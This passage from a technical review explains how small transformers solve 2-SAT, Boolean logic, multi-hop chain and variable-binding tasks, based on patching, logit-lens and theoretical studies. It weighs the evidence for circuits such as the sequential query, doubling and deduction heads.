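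A single neuron can test whether an assignment satisfies a formula by checking that it makes none of the formula's clauses false. For example, setting x₀ to true and the other four variables to false falsifies ten of the 40 possible clauses that join two different variables, including (not x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or x₂). Suppose the formula has ten clauses, attention averages them evenly, and the neuron has a bias of 2. Its weights give −30 to each clause the assignment falsifies and 0 to all others. If the formula contains no false clause, the neuron's input is 2. Each false clause lowers the average by 3, so even one makes the input negative, and the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, outputs 0. These numbers are illustrative, but Palumbo and colleagues show that the model's architecture allows this construction.

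The ReLU is essential, because a network that only gave each clause a number, averaged the numbers, and answered "satisfiable" if the average was positive would misclassify some formulas. The formula (x₀ or x₁)(x₀ or not x₁) is satisfiable, because x₀ can be true. So is (not x₀ or x₁)(not x₀ or not x₁), because x₀ can be false. To get both right, the network would need a positive average for each. The average for all four clauses together lies between those two, so it would also be positive, even though no assignment satisfies all four clauses. Giving some clauses more weight doesn't help if a head's score for a clause depends only on that clause. With a ReLU, a failed test contributes zero and can't cancel a successful one.

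The trained neurons are less regular than those in the construction. For each one, Palumbo and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to predict whether the neuron would be active, given the formula's satisfying assignments. According to these trees, 17 of the 34 neurons respond to a single assignment. Many of the others have exceptions. One is active if the formula is satisfied when only x₁ and x₂ are true, unless it is also satisfied when only x₄ is true or when all five variables are. Such exceptions have no obvious purpose in a truth table. A simpler description ignores them and lists, for each neuron, one or more assignments that should each activate it.

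### Four ways to compare the description with the network

To judge these descriptions, Palumbo and colleagues wrote each one as a program that parses the clauses, computes which of the 34 neurons are active, and answers "satisfiable" if any are. They then needed functions to translate between the program's values and the network's vectors. For example, in the parsing step, one function takes the vector at a clause position and returns the clause it most resembles, and another takes a clause and returns a standard vector.

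With these translations, the researchers tested four requirements, which they call axioms. Two require equivalence, meaning that a step of the program computes the same values as the corresponding part of the network. The other two require replaceability, meaning that the network still gives the same answer when the program's values replace its activations. For each property, they tested each step on its own, using the network's values as input, and also ran the program from the beginning so that errors could accumulate. Both ways of testing gave the same figures for the first two steps. The table shows upper confidence bounds on the share of formulas that fail.

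| Step and description | Intermediate values differ | Network's answer changes after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing the clauses | under 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Testing assignments, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Testing assignments, simpler description | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The simpler description matches the network's intermediate values less well but its final answers better. The network gets 99.76% of formulas right, so any correct 2-SAT program would agree with it about 99.76% of the time, even if it used a completely different method. A disagreement of 0.3% is therefore about what we'd expect from any good solver, and is weak evidence of how this network works. Comparing intermediate values is more informative, and even the description that matches them better gets at least one of the 34 neurons wrong for up to 18% of formulas.

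The final step is also only approximately an "or". The researchers counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but set active neurons to 2 when they put the program's values back into the network. Without this increase, the replacement changed the network's answer for about 25% of formulas with the decision trees and 13% with the simpler description. In the real network, the answer often depends on the combined activation of several moderately active neurons.

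Running the program from the beginning matters because tests of single steps can miss errors that build up. When Palumbo and colleagues replaced 1% of the parsed clauses with random ones, the results of testing each later step on its own stayed the same. But replacing everything up to the second step changed 3.1% of the network's answers, up from 1.3%.

The parsing claim is very well supported. The claim about testing assignments is right in outline but incomplete in detail, and it applies to a small, fixed problem size. Fast algorithms for 2-SAT exist, but this model didn't learn one. With 20 variables there would be over a million assignments, too many for a model with 512 neurons per layer to give each its own neuron.

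### When attention is enough

The two models suggest different answers to the question of which part of a transformer evaluates logic. Some recent theoretical work helps to reconcile them. Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, studied a one-layer transformer that computes functions of several bits by combining two at a time. Each bit is +1 for true or −1 for false. Attention finds the two relevant bits and averages them, and a feedforward function, which plays the part of the MLP, turns the average into a truth value:

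| Average | And | Or | Parity (even number of false bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (both false) | false | false | true |
| 0 (one true) | false | true | false |
| +1 (both true) | true | true | true |

The same attention pattern works for all three functions, and only the function applied afterwards differs. "And" and "or" each need a single cut-off on the average, and if the model answers immediately, choosing the token with the highest logit can supply that cut-off. Parity is true at both ends of the average's range and false in the middle, so it needs a non-linear function of the average. In this analysis, the researchers choose the feedforward function in advance and training adjusts only the attention, so the results show how the computation can be divided between the two but not how an MLP would learn its function.

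If further logic depends on a truth value, the network has to compute that value before it chooses the final token. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer with 280 parameters for nested expressions such as ((1 or 0) and (not 0)). In each pass, attention adds up the codes for an operator and its inputs at the operator's position. The MLP acts as a lookup table that converts this sum into 0 or 1, which replaces the bracketed expression. The next pass repeats this one level further out. In this example, "(1 or 0)" and "(not 0)" both become 1 in the first pass, and "(1 and 1)" becomes 1 in the second.

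The lookup itself can be very small. If s is the number of true inputs and ReLU is the non-linear function, then

$$\mathrm{OR} = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1), \qquad \mathrm{AND} = \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1), \qquad \mathrm{XOR} = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1),$$

where XOR ("exclusive or") is true if exactly one input is. Two neurons are therefore enough for any of these operators. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) includes a design with a two-neuron MLP that switches between the three according to flags in its input, while a single attention head passes the running result one position to the right. Its expected error rate of zero is untested.

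Ito and colleagues first set the weights by hand and proved that the model evaluates expressions of any depth correctly. They then trained it from random weights, using only expressions one or two levels deep, and it still handled deeper ones perfectly. But the architecture uses a special positional encoding that counts brackets to find the innermost expressions, and it restricts attention to within each of them. A standard transformer would have to learn to do both. The experiment shows that training can find the right evaluation step when most of the parsing is built in, which is a weaker result than finding the same circuit in an ordinary model.

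Finding the relevant inputs can be harder than evaluating them. In *Minimalist Softmax Attention Provably Learns Constrained Boolean Functions*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a single attention head without an MLP that must learn which bits enter a large "and" or "or". If training also supplies partial results for pairs of bits, one training step directs attention to the right ones. If it supplies only the final truth value, they prove that no efficient learner can identify the bits, even from exponentially many examples. An "and" of 30 random bits is true about once in a billion cases, so the final values contain almost no information about which bits matter. This difficulty doesn't apply to the puzzles in *A Implies B*, where each operator has two inputs and the prompt names them.

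Those puzzles suit attention for other reasons too. The first token of the proof is the name of a fact, so the model can copy it from the prompt and never has to represent the truth value of "D or E". Each problem contains only one operator, and the model chooses its output right after the last layer of attention. The 2-SAT model has none of these advantages. It must combine ten clauses for each assignment and then combine the results for many assignments, with only one layer left after parsing. A single average over the clauses can't do that, so the model needs a non-linear step between the two combinations.

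Attention-only models may still be able to evaluate nested logic, because softmax is non-linear, attention scores can multiply two quantities, and extra layers can do further steps. It is also unclear whether a model with MLPs would use them for a simple "or". Two larger studies trained models with MLPs. *To See the Unseen* (2026) used ten-layer transformers on propositional problems with up to 9,600 different symbols, and *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) included a transformer with about 1.8 million parameters. But both studies measure how well models generalise to new problems, and researchers would need patching or ablation to find out whether the attention heads or the MLPs evaluate the operators.

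## Multi-hop inference: one hop per layer, and the alternatives

Chains of simple rules need only lookups, unlike the logic puzzles. The facts may be in the prompt, where attention can read them, or in the weights, if the model learned them during training. Their location matters because every layer can read the same prompt but has only its own weights.

### Guessing among the chain ends

The three-layer model of Guo and colleagues has one head per layer and reads its facts from the prompt. Each sequence has 23 tokens: a start marker, ten pairs that form five two-hop chains, a query and the answer. Each sequence uses 15 of the 30 available symbols. The chains can interleave, but a chain's first pair always comes before its second.

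The model improved slowly for about 400 training steps, by which time it gave all five chain ends roughly equal probabilities. Around step 800 its accuracy jumped, and it soon answered almost perfectly.

When Guo and colleagues skipped all the MLPs, accuracy stayed nearly the same throughout training, so only the three attention heads need explaining.

The prompt `A B, D E, B C, E F, A` illustrates how the model guesses. We call the left token of each pair the parent and the right token the child. Only the chain ends, C and F, appear as children but never as parents.

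| Symbols | Appear as a child | Appear as a parent | Effect on their logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D (starts) | no | yes | down |
| B, E (bridges) | yes | yes | up and down, roughly cancelling |
| C, F (ends) | yes | no | up |

The last two layers compute this balance. In the second layer, each child attends equally to all the parents before it and copies a mixture of them. In the third, the query attends equally to all the children. The information copied from each child raises that child's logit and lowers the logits of the parents in its mixture. B's own position as a child raises its logit, while C and F, which come after B appears as a parent, lower it. Nothing lowers the logits of C or F. This computation doesn't depend on the identity of the query, so the model can't determine which end is correct.

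Guo and colleagues checked the signs with the logit lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by the model's output matrix to show which tokens it makes more likely. At step 400, the value vector of an end token raised that token's own logit by 7.14 on average. It lowered the logits of bridges earlier in the prompt by 1.55, but changed those of later bridges by only 0.02. The suppression therefore depends on which tokens came earlier in the prompt, and isn't a fixed association between symbols.

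The account of the first layer at step 400 is less consistent. According to the main text, each child already copies its parent, but according to the appendix, every token attends evenly to all earlier ones. The guessing should work either way, because the model can tell parents from children by position.

### One hop per layer

After the jump, the model uses what Guo and colleagues call the sequential query. In the first layer, each child copies its parent, so the position of the first B holds B together with a record of A. The head at the final position then does one lookup in each remaining layer:

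| Layer | What the head looks for | Where it reads | What it copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a record of A | the B in "A B" | B |
| 3 | a record of B | the C in "B C" | C |

The second layer is an ordinary induction head. The third does the same search, but its query comes from the second layer's output.

The evidence for the sequential query comes mainly from attention maps, which can mislead. They are unlikely to do so in this model because each layer has only one head, the MLPs are idle, and at step 10,000 the query attends almost exclusively to the positions in the table.

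Guo and colleagues also wanted to know whether the sequential query causes the jump in accuracy. They wrote a model with just three parameters, α, β and γ, which control how strongly each child attends to its parent, the query to the bridge, and the query to the end. The attention weights are

$$w_1 = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+N}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{e^{\beta w_1}}{e^{\beta w_1}+2N}, \qquad w_3 = \frac{e^{\gamma w_1 w_2}}{e^{\gamma w_1 w_2}+2N},$$

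where N reflects the length of the prompt. The probability of the right answer rises with w₃. This model has no means of guessing among the ends. If guessing causes the slow early improvement and the sequential query causes the jump, the early improvement should disappear and the jump should remain.

The loss stayed flat for about 1,000 steps and then fell abruptly as all three parameters grew together. The equations suggest that this happened because each parameter has little effect until the others have grown. If N is 23 and all three parameters start at zero, w₁ is about 0.04 and w₂ about 0.02, so raising γ by 1 raises the third head's score by less than 0.001. As the parameters grow, each one increases the effect of the others.

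The simulation shows that learning the sequential query is enough to produce a jump. It is weaker evidence about the transformer, because nobody tested the real network with the guessing mechanism removed. The step counts aren't comparable either, since the two models used different optimisers and learning rates.

### Keeping two symbols apart in one vector

The sequential query requires the position of B to hold both B and a record of A without confusing them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain how this can work in *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*. If a and b are the embeddings of A and B, and W is the product of a head's value and output matrices, the position of B holds b + aW after the first layer. A later head can multiply this vector by the transpose of W. If W is like a random matrix and the vectors have many dimensions, the result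 is close to a, with b reduced to low-level noise. Each head's W gives the model another buffer, a separate part of the residual stream in which to store a symbol.

For a hop to work, the query must extract the current symbol from one buffer and the key must extract the same symbol from another. The matrices that do this should then multiply to roughly the identity matrix. Wang, Wang and colleagues found this pattern in a three-layer, one-head model trained on two-hop chains. The match doesn't depend on which symbol is in the buffers, so it should also work for symbols the model has never seen. Accuracy was 100% on new prompts with familiar symbols and over 82% when the bridge symbol was absent from training.

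A further experiment tested whether separate buffers help a model learn. With only 30,000 training examples, the three-layer model failed to learn two-hop chains. Adding a fixed random matrix with a trainable strength to each layer's weights gives the model an extra buffer from the start. This greatly improved its accuracy on new problems under many settings. Adding the identity matrix instead had no effect, which makes sense because the identity matrix copies a into the space that b already occupies. The model of Guo and colleagues also keeps copies separate. Its value vectors were less similar to the token embeddings than two random vectors of that length would be.

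### Eight hops in nine layers or in five

The sequential query needs one layer to make the records and one for each hop, so k hops take k + 1 layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, proved that a transformer can do k hops in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (the brackets mean rounding down). It needs only one head per layer and vectors of constant size. In their version of the task, each hop is one induction-head lookup.

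The doubling method saves layers by updating many positions at once. Suppose the eight-hop chain A B, B C, C D, and so on up to H I is followed by the query A, whose answer is I. In the sequential query, only the final position makes progress after the first layer. In the doubling method, the position of every child also traces the chain backwards. After the first layer, the position of I holds a record of H, one step back. In the second layer, it attends to the position where H is a child and copies the record there, which is G. The other children do the same, so all the records now reach two steps back. The third layer extends this to four steps, and the fourth to eight.

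| After layer | Sequential query: symbol at the final position | Doubling: record at the position of I |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | H |
| 2 | B | G |
| 3 | C | E |
| 4 | D | A |
| 5 | E | the query A matches this record and reads the answer, I |
| 6 to 9 | F, G, H, I | |

Doubling thus takes five layers, while the sequential query takes nine. At 16 hops, doubling takes six layers and the sequential query takes 17. At two hops, both take three.

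Sanford and colleagues show that, assuming a widely believed conjecture, a transformer's depth must grow at least in proportion to log k if the model is small compared with the number of hops. The conjecture is that a network of computers with limited memory can't quickly tell one large ring of connections from two rings half the size. Nobody has proved a similar limit on transformers without an unproven assumption.

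Doubling relies on attention's ability to match any position with any other. Sanford and colleagues proved that recurrent networks, which process tokens in order, need either k layers or a width that grows with the prompt's length. The same is true of some approximations to attention that take less compute. But *Fast attention mechanisms* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an approximation using only close matches between queries and keys can still follow k hops at nearly the optimal depth.

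### How far a fixed depth can reach

In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) work out how many hops an idealised transformer with L layers can make before it has to answer. The first layer joins the two tokens of each pair. In every later layer, each position receives everything held at any earlier position with which it shares a symbol. The model's vectors are assumed to be long enough to hold all this information.

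Under these rules, the maximum number of hops the model can make is between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2, depending on the order of the pairs in the prompt. The lower figure applies when the pairs are in chain order, because each position can then add only one neighbouring stretch of the chain to its own per layer, which roughly doubles the length. In a more favourable order, a position can add the stretches before and after its own in the same layer, which roughly triples the length.

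| Layers | Sequential query | Idealised limit, worst order | Idealised limit, best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 15 | 40 |
| 6 | 5 | 31 | 121 |

The figures for the worst order match those from the formula of Sanford and colleagues, which allows up to 15 hops in five layers. Tian and colleagues also trained a three-layer model with long vectors and report that it reached the predicted maximum. The limits hold only for their matching rules, though, and a real model may run out of room in its vectors long before it reaches 121 hops.

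### Why training finds the slower method

Guo and colleagues' model learned the sequential query, though it had enough layers for either method. Both methods take three layers for two hops, so the number of layers required doesn't explain why the model learned one and not the other. Guo and colleagues report this preference without establishing its cause.

Their three-parameter model doesn't explain it either. In the doubling method, the position of C uses its record of B to find the first B and copies the record of A stored there. The query then matches that copy. Writing down the attention weights for these steps under the same simplifications gives the same three equations, so a jump in accuracy would be just as likely with doubling.

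The sequential method could be easier to learn than doubling, for a reason the equations leave out. Under doubling, the query at C has to match the token B, which occurs twice in the prompt, and only the first occurrence has a record of A. Unless the head also learns to use position, half its attention will go to the wrong B. The sequential query matches records instead, and only one position has the right record. Guo and colleagues didn't test whether this makes learning easier.

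The training signal may matter too. Guo and colleagues trained their model to predict only the answer at the end of the prompt. Sanford and colleagues trained theirs to give the k-hop result at every position, which directly rewards lookups at the intermediate positions, and doubling needs those lookups.

Those models did beat one hop per layer. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on random strings of 100 tokens, with 0 to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for four hops, five layers for eight, and six layers for 16. A sequential query could do only five hops in six layers. The attention patterns also matched intermediate steps of the doubling construction. Training therefore found the faster doubling method when the model had too few layers for the sequential one, every position had a target, and the training data included easy problems as well as hard ones.

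Some theory suggests that the easy problems are important. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies chains that alternate between a lookup in the prompt and a lookup in a hidden table that the model must learn. A transformer with log₂ k + 1 layers can represent the solution for k such double steps when k is a power of two. But if all the training examples have k double steps, a broad class of learning methods that resembles gradient descent needs a number of examples or computations that grows exponentially with k. Intuitively, one wrong entry in a hidden table can make the final answer wrong, so learning only some of the tables does little to improve the model's answers.

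Wang, Nichani and colleagues proved that adding shorter chains of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on lets gradient descent learn the task with a number of examples that grows only polynomially, whether the short chains come first or are mixed in with the long ones. The hidden tables make this task so hard to learn, so the result doesn't prove that training needs short chains when the prompt contains all the facts. But Sanford and colleagues also had difficulty training their models without short chains.

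### An earlier case: backward chaining in trees

A year before the two-hop study, *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) found a circuit that takes one hop per layer. Each prompt lists the edges of a 16-node binary tree, then a goal and the root, and the model must write the path from the root to the goal. The model has six layers, one head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. It got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

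The first step is the hard part because the root may have two children, and the model has to pick the one that leads to the goal. It works backward from the goal, since each node has only one parent and the path up never branches. The first layer copies each edge's parent to the position of its child, and copies the goal to the final position. Each later layer climbs one level, so six layers can climb five edges. Brinkmann and colleagues call the attention heads that do the climbing deduction heads. They copy the token before a match, whereas induction heads copy the token after it.

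To test this, the researchers ran the model on one tree but replaced one head's output with that head's output from another tree. They chose pairs of trees in which the head should be writing the same node, such as the one two levels above the goal. The two trees can differ in every other way, which makes this a strong test. If the account is right, the swap shouldn't hurt performance. For paths of up to five edges, the model kept nearly all of its performance.

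For longer paths, the model also uses positions whose own tokens are no longer needed, such as commas, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens. While the final position climbs the tree from the goal, some registers climb from other nodes, and the model later joins the pieces. Suppose the final position holds the path from B to C to the goal, and a register holds the path from A to E to B. Joining them at B extends the final position's path two levels up in one step.

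Patching supports this. When the researchers replaced the contents of the registers after layer 4 with those from another tree, the output didn't change for goals up to four edges away and hardly changed for five, but the effect was large for goals farther away. The model didn't depend on the registers completely, because it also has a fallback. The last two heads favour children of the current node that have children of their own, which is a good guess when the goal is far away. They do this by raising the logit of each edge's parent and lowering that of its child, leaving out the edges that start at the current node. The two-hop model used the same kind of method for guessing, with the signs reversed.

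Registers let the model go further than one hop per layer without a full doubling method. The analysis is limited because the researchers gave each node different tokens as a parent and as a child, and examined only prompts that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. They saw signs that the model uses different registers for other edge orders.

### Writing the steps out instead

All of these circuits have to finish the chain before the model writes its next token. Wang, Wang and colleagues point out that two layers are enough for any number of hops if the model may write down intermediate results. The model does one hop, writes the result as a new token, and continues from there. It can also reuse the same buffers for each hop, whereas a model that doesn't write down its intermediate results needs a new buffer for each one.

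In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that even a one-layer transformer can learn the tree task this way. The model first writes the path from the goal up to the root, then writes it again in reverse. One head finds the next node, and another tracks whether the model is still moving up the tree or has reached the root and should reverse direction. One layer is enough because the input already combines the parent and child of each edge in one vector.

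Writing out the steps makes the output longer but seems to make training easier. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer must write at least k tokens to do k hops, unless its size grows with the prompt. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) reports that relatively shallow models can learn to write out their steps from limited data, while doing the steps across layers takes deeper models and more training.

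### When the facts are in the weights

In the second setting, the facts are not in the prompt. A question such as "In what year was Barack's wife born?" requires the model to recall that his wife is Michelle and then that Michelle was born in 1964. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) uses an artificial version of this task with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 facts, such as "entity 12, relation 7, entity 340", for 40,000 in total. A two-hop question has three tokens: an entity and two relations.

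The model has eight layers and trains on every fact individually. It also trains on many two-hop questions, but these involve only 95% of the facts. The model can then be tested on two kinds of new two-hop questions. The first kind uses facts that the model has seen in other two-hop questions. The second uses facts from the reserved 5%, which the model has seen only individually.

After about 14,000 training steps, the model had learned its training examples almost perfectly but had never scored above 9.2% on new questions about the familiar facts. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly. This delayed improvement is known as grokking. On the reserved facts, the model did not improve even after two million steps.

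The researchers found the circuit using the logit lens and a form of activation patching. The lower five layers look up the first fact, place the bridge entity at the position of the first relation, and keep the second relation at its own position. The upper layers then use the bridge entity and the second relation to look up the second fact.

Before grokking, the bridge was already readable at layer 5, but patching it had very little effect on the answer. The effect grew as accuracy on new questions improved. So the model mainly acquired the second lookup during grokking. Before that, it had probably memorised the answer to each training question.

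Wang, Yue and colleagues explain the change by how much the model has to store. With 7.2 two-hop training questions for every fact, memorising means storing 8.2 items per fact. The two-step circuit stores at most two copies of each fact, one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers. Training included weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours the solution that stores less. As this explanation predicts, the model generalised sooner with more two-hop questions per fact or with stronger weight decay.

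It also explains the failure on the reserved facts. The upper layers need their own copy of any fact they look up, and training does not reward storing one that never appears as a second hop. The researchers confirmed that the logit lens showed the correct bridge at layer 5 for reserved facts too, so the first hop works. The second hop fails because the upper layers have no copy of the fact.

Two further results support this account. When the task was to compare an attribute of two entities, such as their ages, the model also succeeded on reserved facts. It can look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, so one copy of each fact is enough. Sharing weights across layers, which gives the upper layers access to the same facts as the lower ones, improved two-hop accuracy on reserved facts.

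The sequential query doesn't have this problem, because the second and third layers read the same prompt. So a model that follows new chains in a prompt may still be unable to combine two facts stored in its weights.

### What the identity bridge changed

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, found that a small addition to the training data can let models combine facts in ways they didn't see in training. Their models train only on single facts, of the form "a, r₁ gives b" and "b, r₂ gives c". The subjects (a), bridges (b) and answers (c) are separate sets of symbols. Standard models fail to answer the two-hop question "a, r₁, r₂" with c. The addition, called the identity bridge, is one trivial example for each bridge entity, "b gives b".

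The reasoning is that a model can learn b as an output and as an input without connecting the two. Lin and colleagues took the model's activation for "a, r₁" and substituted it for b in "b, r₂". If the model treated the two as the same entity, it should have answered c, but without the identity examples it failed completely. This test adds to the findings of Wang, Yue and colleagues because the logit lens only shows which output a vector favours. It can reveal the bridge as an output, but it can't show that later layers can use it as an input.

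With the identity examples, several types of transformer got nearly every two-hop question right in the simplest version of the task. They may not have done it in two steps, because Lin and colleagues obtained similar results with a much simpler model, in which each input token adds a fixed set of numbers to the logits. In this model, r₁ favours bridges in general and r₂ favours answers in general, so the information that picks out a particular bridge or answer has to come from the subject, a.

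The model learns from the single facts that a goes with b, and from the identity examples and second-hop facts that b goes with both b and c. Gradient descent tends to find solutions that reuse the same patterns, so a also acquires b's link to c, and the model can go from a to c without looking up b. Lin and colleagues proved that in the simplest version of the task, with many entities, this model answers every two-hop question correctly if it is trained on the identity examples and fails on all of them otherwise.

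They call this a shortcut. Accuracy fell in both the simple model and the standard transformers when the task was made harder by raising the number of first relations from one to nine, which gave each subject up to nine possible answers. We'd expect this drop if the models link subjects directly to answers. Such a link can narrow the options to the answers that belong to a, but r₁ adds the same numbers for every subject, so it can't pick out the right answer for each one.

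Smaller initial weights or stronger weight decay restored much of the lost accuracy. In those models, the activations for "a, r₁" also moved closer to those for b, as expected if the model finds the bridge first. Lin and colleagues show this with two-dimensional plots of the activations, which suggest but don't establish that the second lookup uses the bridge.

The identity bridge therefore shows that standard transformers can sometimes combine facts they have seen only separately, but not that they use a two-hop circuit to do so. The task is also much simpler than the one with 200 relations, with only one second relation and at most nine first relations. It is still an open question whether identity examples would help with the reserved facts in the larger task.

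## Following variable assignments and computing with the values

A program such as b=8, q=b, z=q is a chain of lookups, like the chains in the two-hop task. Wu and colleagues' model carries the 8 forward while it reads the program. A transformer could instead wait for the query z and then follow the chain back to 8, as the sequential query does.

### From the number to the query

The model has 12 layers with eight heads each, a residual stream of 512 dimensions and 37.8 million parameters. Wu and colleagues trained it on 450,000 programs, each with 16 lines of assignments and a query such as `#z:` on line 17. Every character is a token, and the model predicts the answer at the colon.

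To find out where the number goes, the researchers used pairs of programs that differ only in the root value, such as b=8 and b=3. They patched the residual stream one position and one layer at a time, and also the output of each head. The table shows the route for the program above (6.5 means head 5 in layer 6).

| The number moves from | To | Main heads |
|---|---|---|
| 8 in b=8 | b in q=b | 6.5, and to a lesser extent 7.7 |
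| b in q=b | q in z=q | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| q in z=q | z in the query | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| z in the query | the colon | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

The two middle steps overlap, most clearly in head 8.3. Wu and colleagues take this overlap as evidence that the model represents the number similarly at each hop.

So the model retrieves the 8 at the line q=b, before any query appears. If the query could be about any of several chains, the model therefore has to carry numbers along all of them, including those that turn out to be distractors. This is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' view that the model tracks only the bindings needed for the answer. Their patches followed only the queried chain, so they don't show that the model ignores the others.

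### A shortcut that survives training

For the first 800 training steps, accuracy was about 12%, because the model had learned only that the answer is a digit. Accuracy then rose sharply to 56% and stayed near that level until around step 14,000, when it began a second sharp rise to above 99%. Five further runs with different random seeds produced accuracy curves of the same shape.

During the plateau at 56%, the model mostly answered with the number on line 1, and it was right over 90% of the time when the answer was on that line. It sometimes chose the number on line 2 instead, and it was right on about 65% of the programs whose answer was there. These guesses often succeed because the program generator tends to start long chains early.

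The final model still uses the line-1 shortcut. If the chain has two to four hops and starts on line 1, layer 1 copies the number directly to the colon, bypassing the lines in between. Patching the activation at the colon right after that layer makes the model output the new number over 80% of the time. The line-2 shortcut faded as the general method developed.

Wu and colleagues found separate evidence by testing the model on programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. A simple explanation is that the shortcut relies on distance. Each of the 16 assignments in a training program takes four tokens, so the number on line 1 is always 64 tokens before the colon. A head can learn to read from that distance without matching any names, but the distance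 changes with the length of the program.

Wu and colleagues say that the general method overrides the shortcut only when necessary. If the model also carried the line-1 number along its chain during patching, the original number would reach the colon in a later layer and compete with the patched one. The model usually answers with the patched number, so the general method seems to contribute little in these programs. Perhaps the number on line 1 is the model's default answer unless another number reaches the colon. The three-layer logic model similarly solves the operator chain by default, unless a signal for the linear chain is present.

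### Separate directions for names and numbers

Patching a head's output shows where the number arrives, but not how the head found the right line. To fetch the value of q for the line z=q, a head needs to find the line that assigns a value to q. This is easiest if the position of b in q=b holds both the name q and the number 8.

Wu and colleagues looked for both numbers and variable names in the vectors entering layer 6, at the tokens to the right of the equals signs. They left out programs that the line-1 shortcut could solve. They reduced the 512 dimensions to 256 principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, and then trained two linear classifiers with a penalty that favours using few components. One predicted the number on the right of the line, and the other predicted the variable name on the left. This selected 10 components for numbers and 26 for names.

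The name classifier is more informative than the number classifier. It recovers the letter on the left from a vector on the right, so some earlier head must have moved the name there. The number classifier could succeed on a line such as b=8 just by reading the token's own embedding. Neither classifier shows that the model uses these components.

The researchers therefore swapped only the selected components of the vector between an original program and a counterfactual one. The swap had the intended effect in 92.17% of cases for numbers and 87.08% for names. This result is good evidence that address and payload occupy different directions of the same vector, and that later layers use both. The experiment doesn't identify which head matches which name, because that would require patching queries and keys separately.

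### The gap in four-hop programs

According to Wu and colleagues, the model has learned a general way to follow chains of any depth, but their patching results do not show this for the longest training chains. If we add the line k=z to the example and ask for k, the patches show the number moving from 8 to the b in q=b, and then the signal disappears. The model still answers correctly, so the number must reach the colon by a route the experiment missed.

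The measure may be part of the reason. Wu and colleagues count a patch as a success only if it makes the new number the model's top answer. If the number travels by two routes and a patch changes only one, the old number can remain the top answer, and the patch counts as a failure.

The model may also join up the names at the far end of the chain. While the number moves from b to q, the model could determine at the later lines that k leads to q. A single lookup from the query would then fetch the number. The deduction-head model joins partial paths in much the same way for distant goals. Changing the root number can't reveal such a step, but changing a middle link, such as from z=q to z=d, might.

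Wu and colleagues also tested chains of up to 13 hops, and accuracy stayed high if the answer wasn't in the first lines. The circuit they found can't explain this result, because its hops take place in layers 6 to 9, at roughly one per layer, which leaves room for only about four. The long chains may also be easier than they seem, which would make the result weaker evidence for a general method. If these programs had 16 assignments, like the training programs, a 13-hop chain leaves only three other lines, so the number that starts the chain must be on one of the first four lines. When it isn't on line 1, a model could do well by choosing among the other three without following 13 links.

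The patching evidence therefore supports one lookup per hop for chains of up to three assignments that don't start on line 1, although the signal weakens towards the end of these chains. For longer chains, the only evidence is accuracy.

### Fetching a number in order to add it

The task of Exoo and colleagues requires the model to compute with the values it looks up, but it has no chains. Each prompt assigns numbers to some of 12 variables and then poses a sum modulo 59, where counting restarts at 0 after 58, so 42 + 30 is 13. Either operand can be a number or a variable. The model has two layers with one head each, and only the second layer has an MLP, with 512 neurons. The model has no biases or normalisation, which makes the weights easier to analyse directly.

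Suppose b=17 and a=42, and the model must compute b+19. The input is the tokens b 17 and a 42, with padding at random places, followed by + b 19 =. The model outputs the answer at the equals sign.

| Position | After the first layer | Role in the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17, with a record of b | matches the record of b at "=" and supplies 17 |
| 42 | 42, with a record of a | no match |
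| 19 | 19 | supplies 19 directly |
| = | records of the operands b and 19 | collects 17 and 19, which the MLP adds to give 36 |

In the first layer, each assigned number has to attend to the variable just before it. The head uses both token identity and position to do this. It gives variables higher attention scores when the query is a number or is at a position where assignments occur, and scores generally increase for positions further to the right. With causal masking, the most recent variable gets the highest score, and this is the correct one.

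The equals sign attends to the two operands in the first layer and copies them. This step is necessary because the equals sign isn't the name to look up, unlike the last token in an ordinary induction problem. The first head therefore supplies part of the second head's query as well as its keys. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues studied, only the keys depended significantly on earlier heads.

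Exoo and colleagues checked the match by calculating the second head's scores for every pair of variable records, and found that they are highest when both records are of the same variable. They also compared the vector entering the MLP with the sum of what the second head's OV part would copy from the two numbers. The two point in almost the same direction, whether the prompt gives the numbers directly or through variables. The MLP receives nearly the same input for 17+19 as for b+19 when b is 17, so it doesn't need a separate method for variables.

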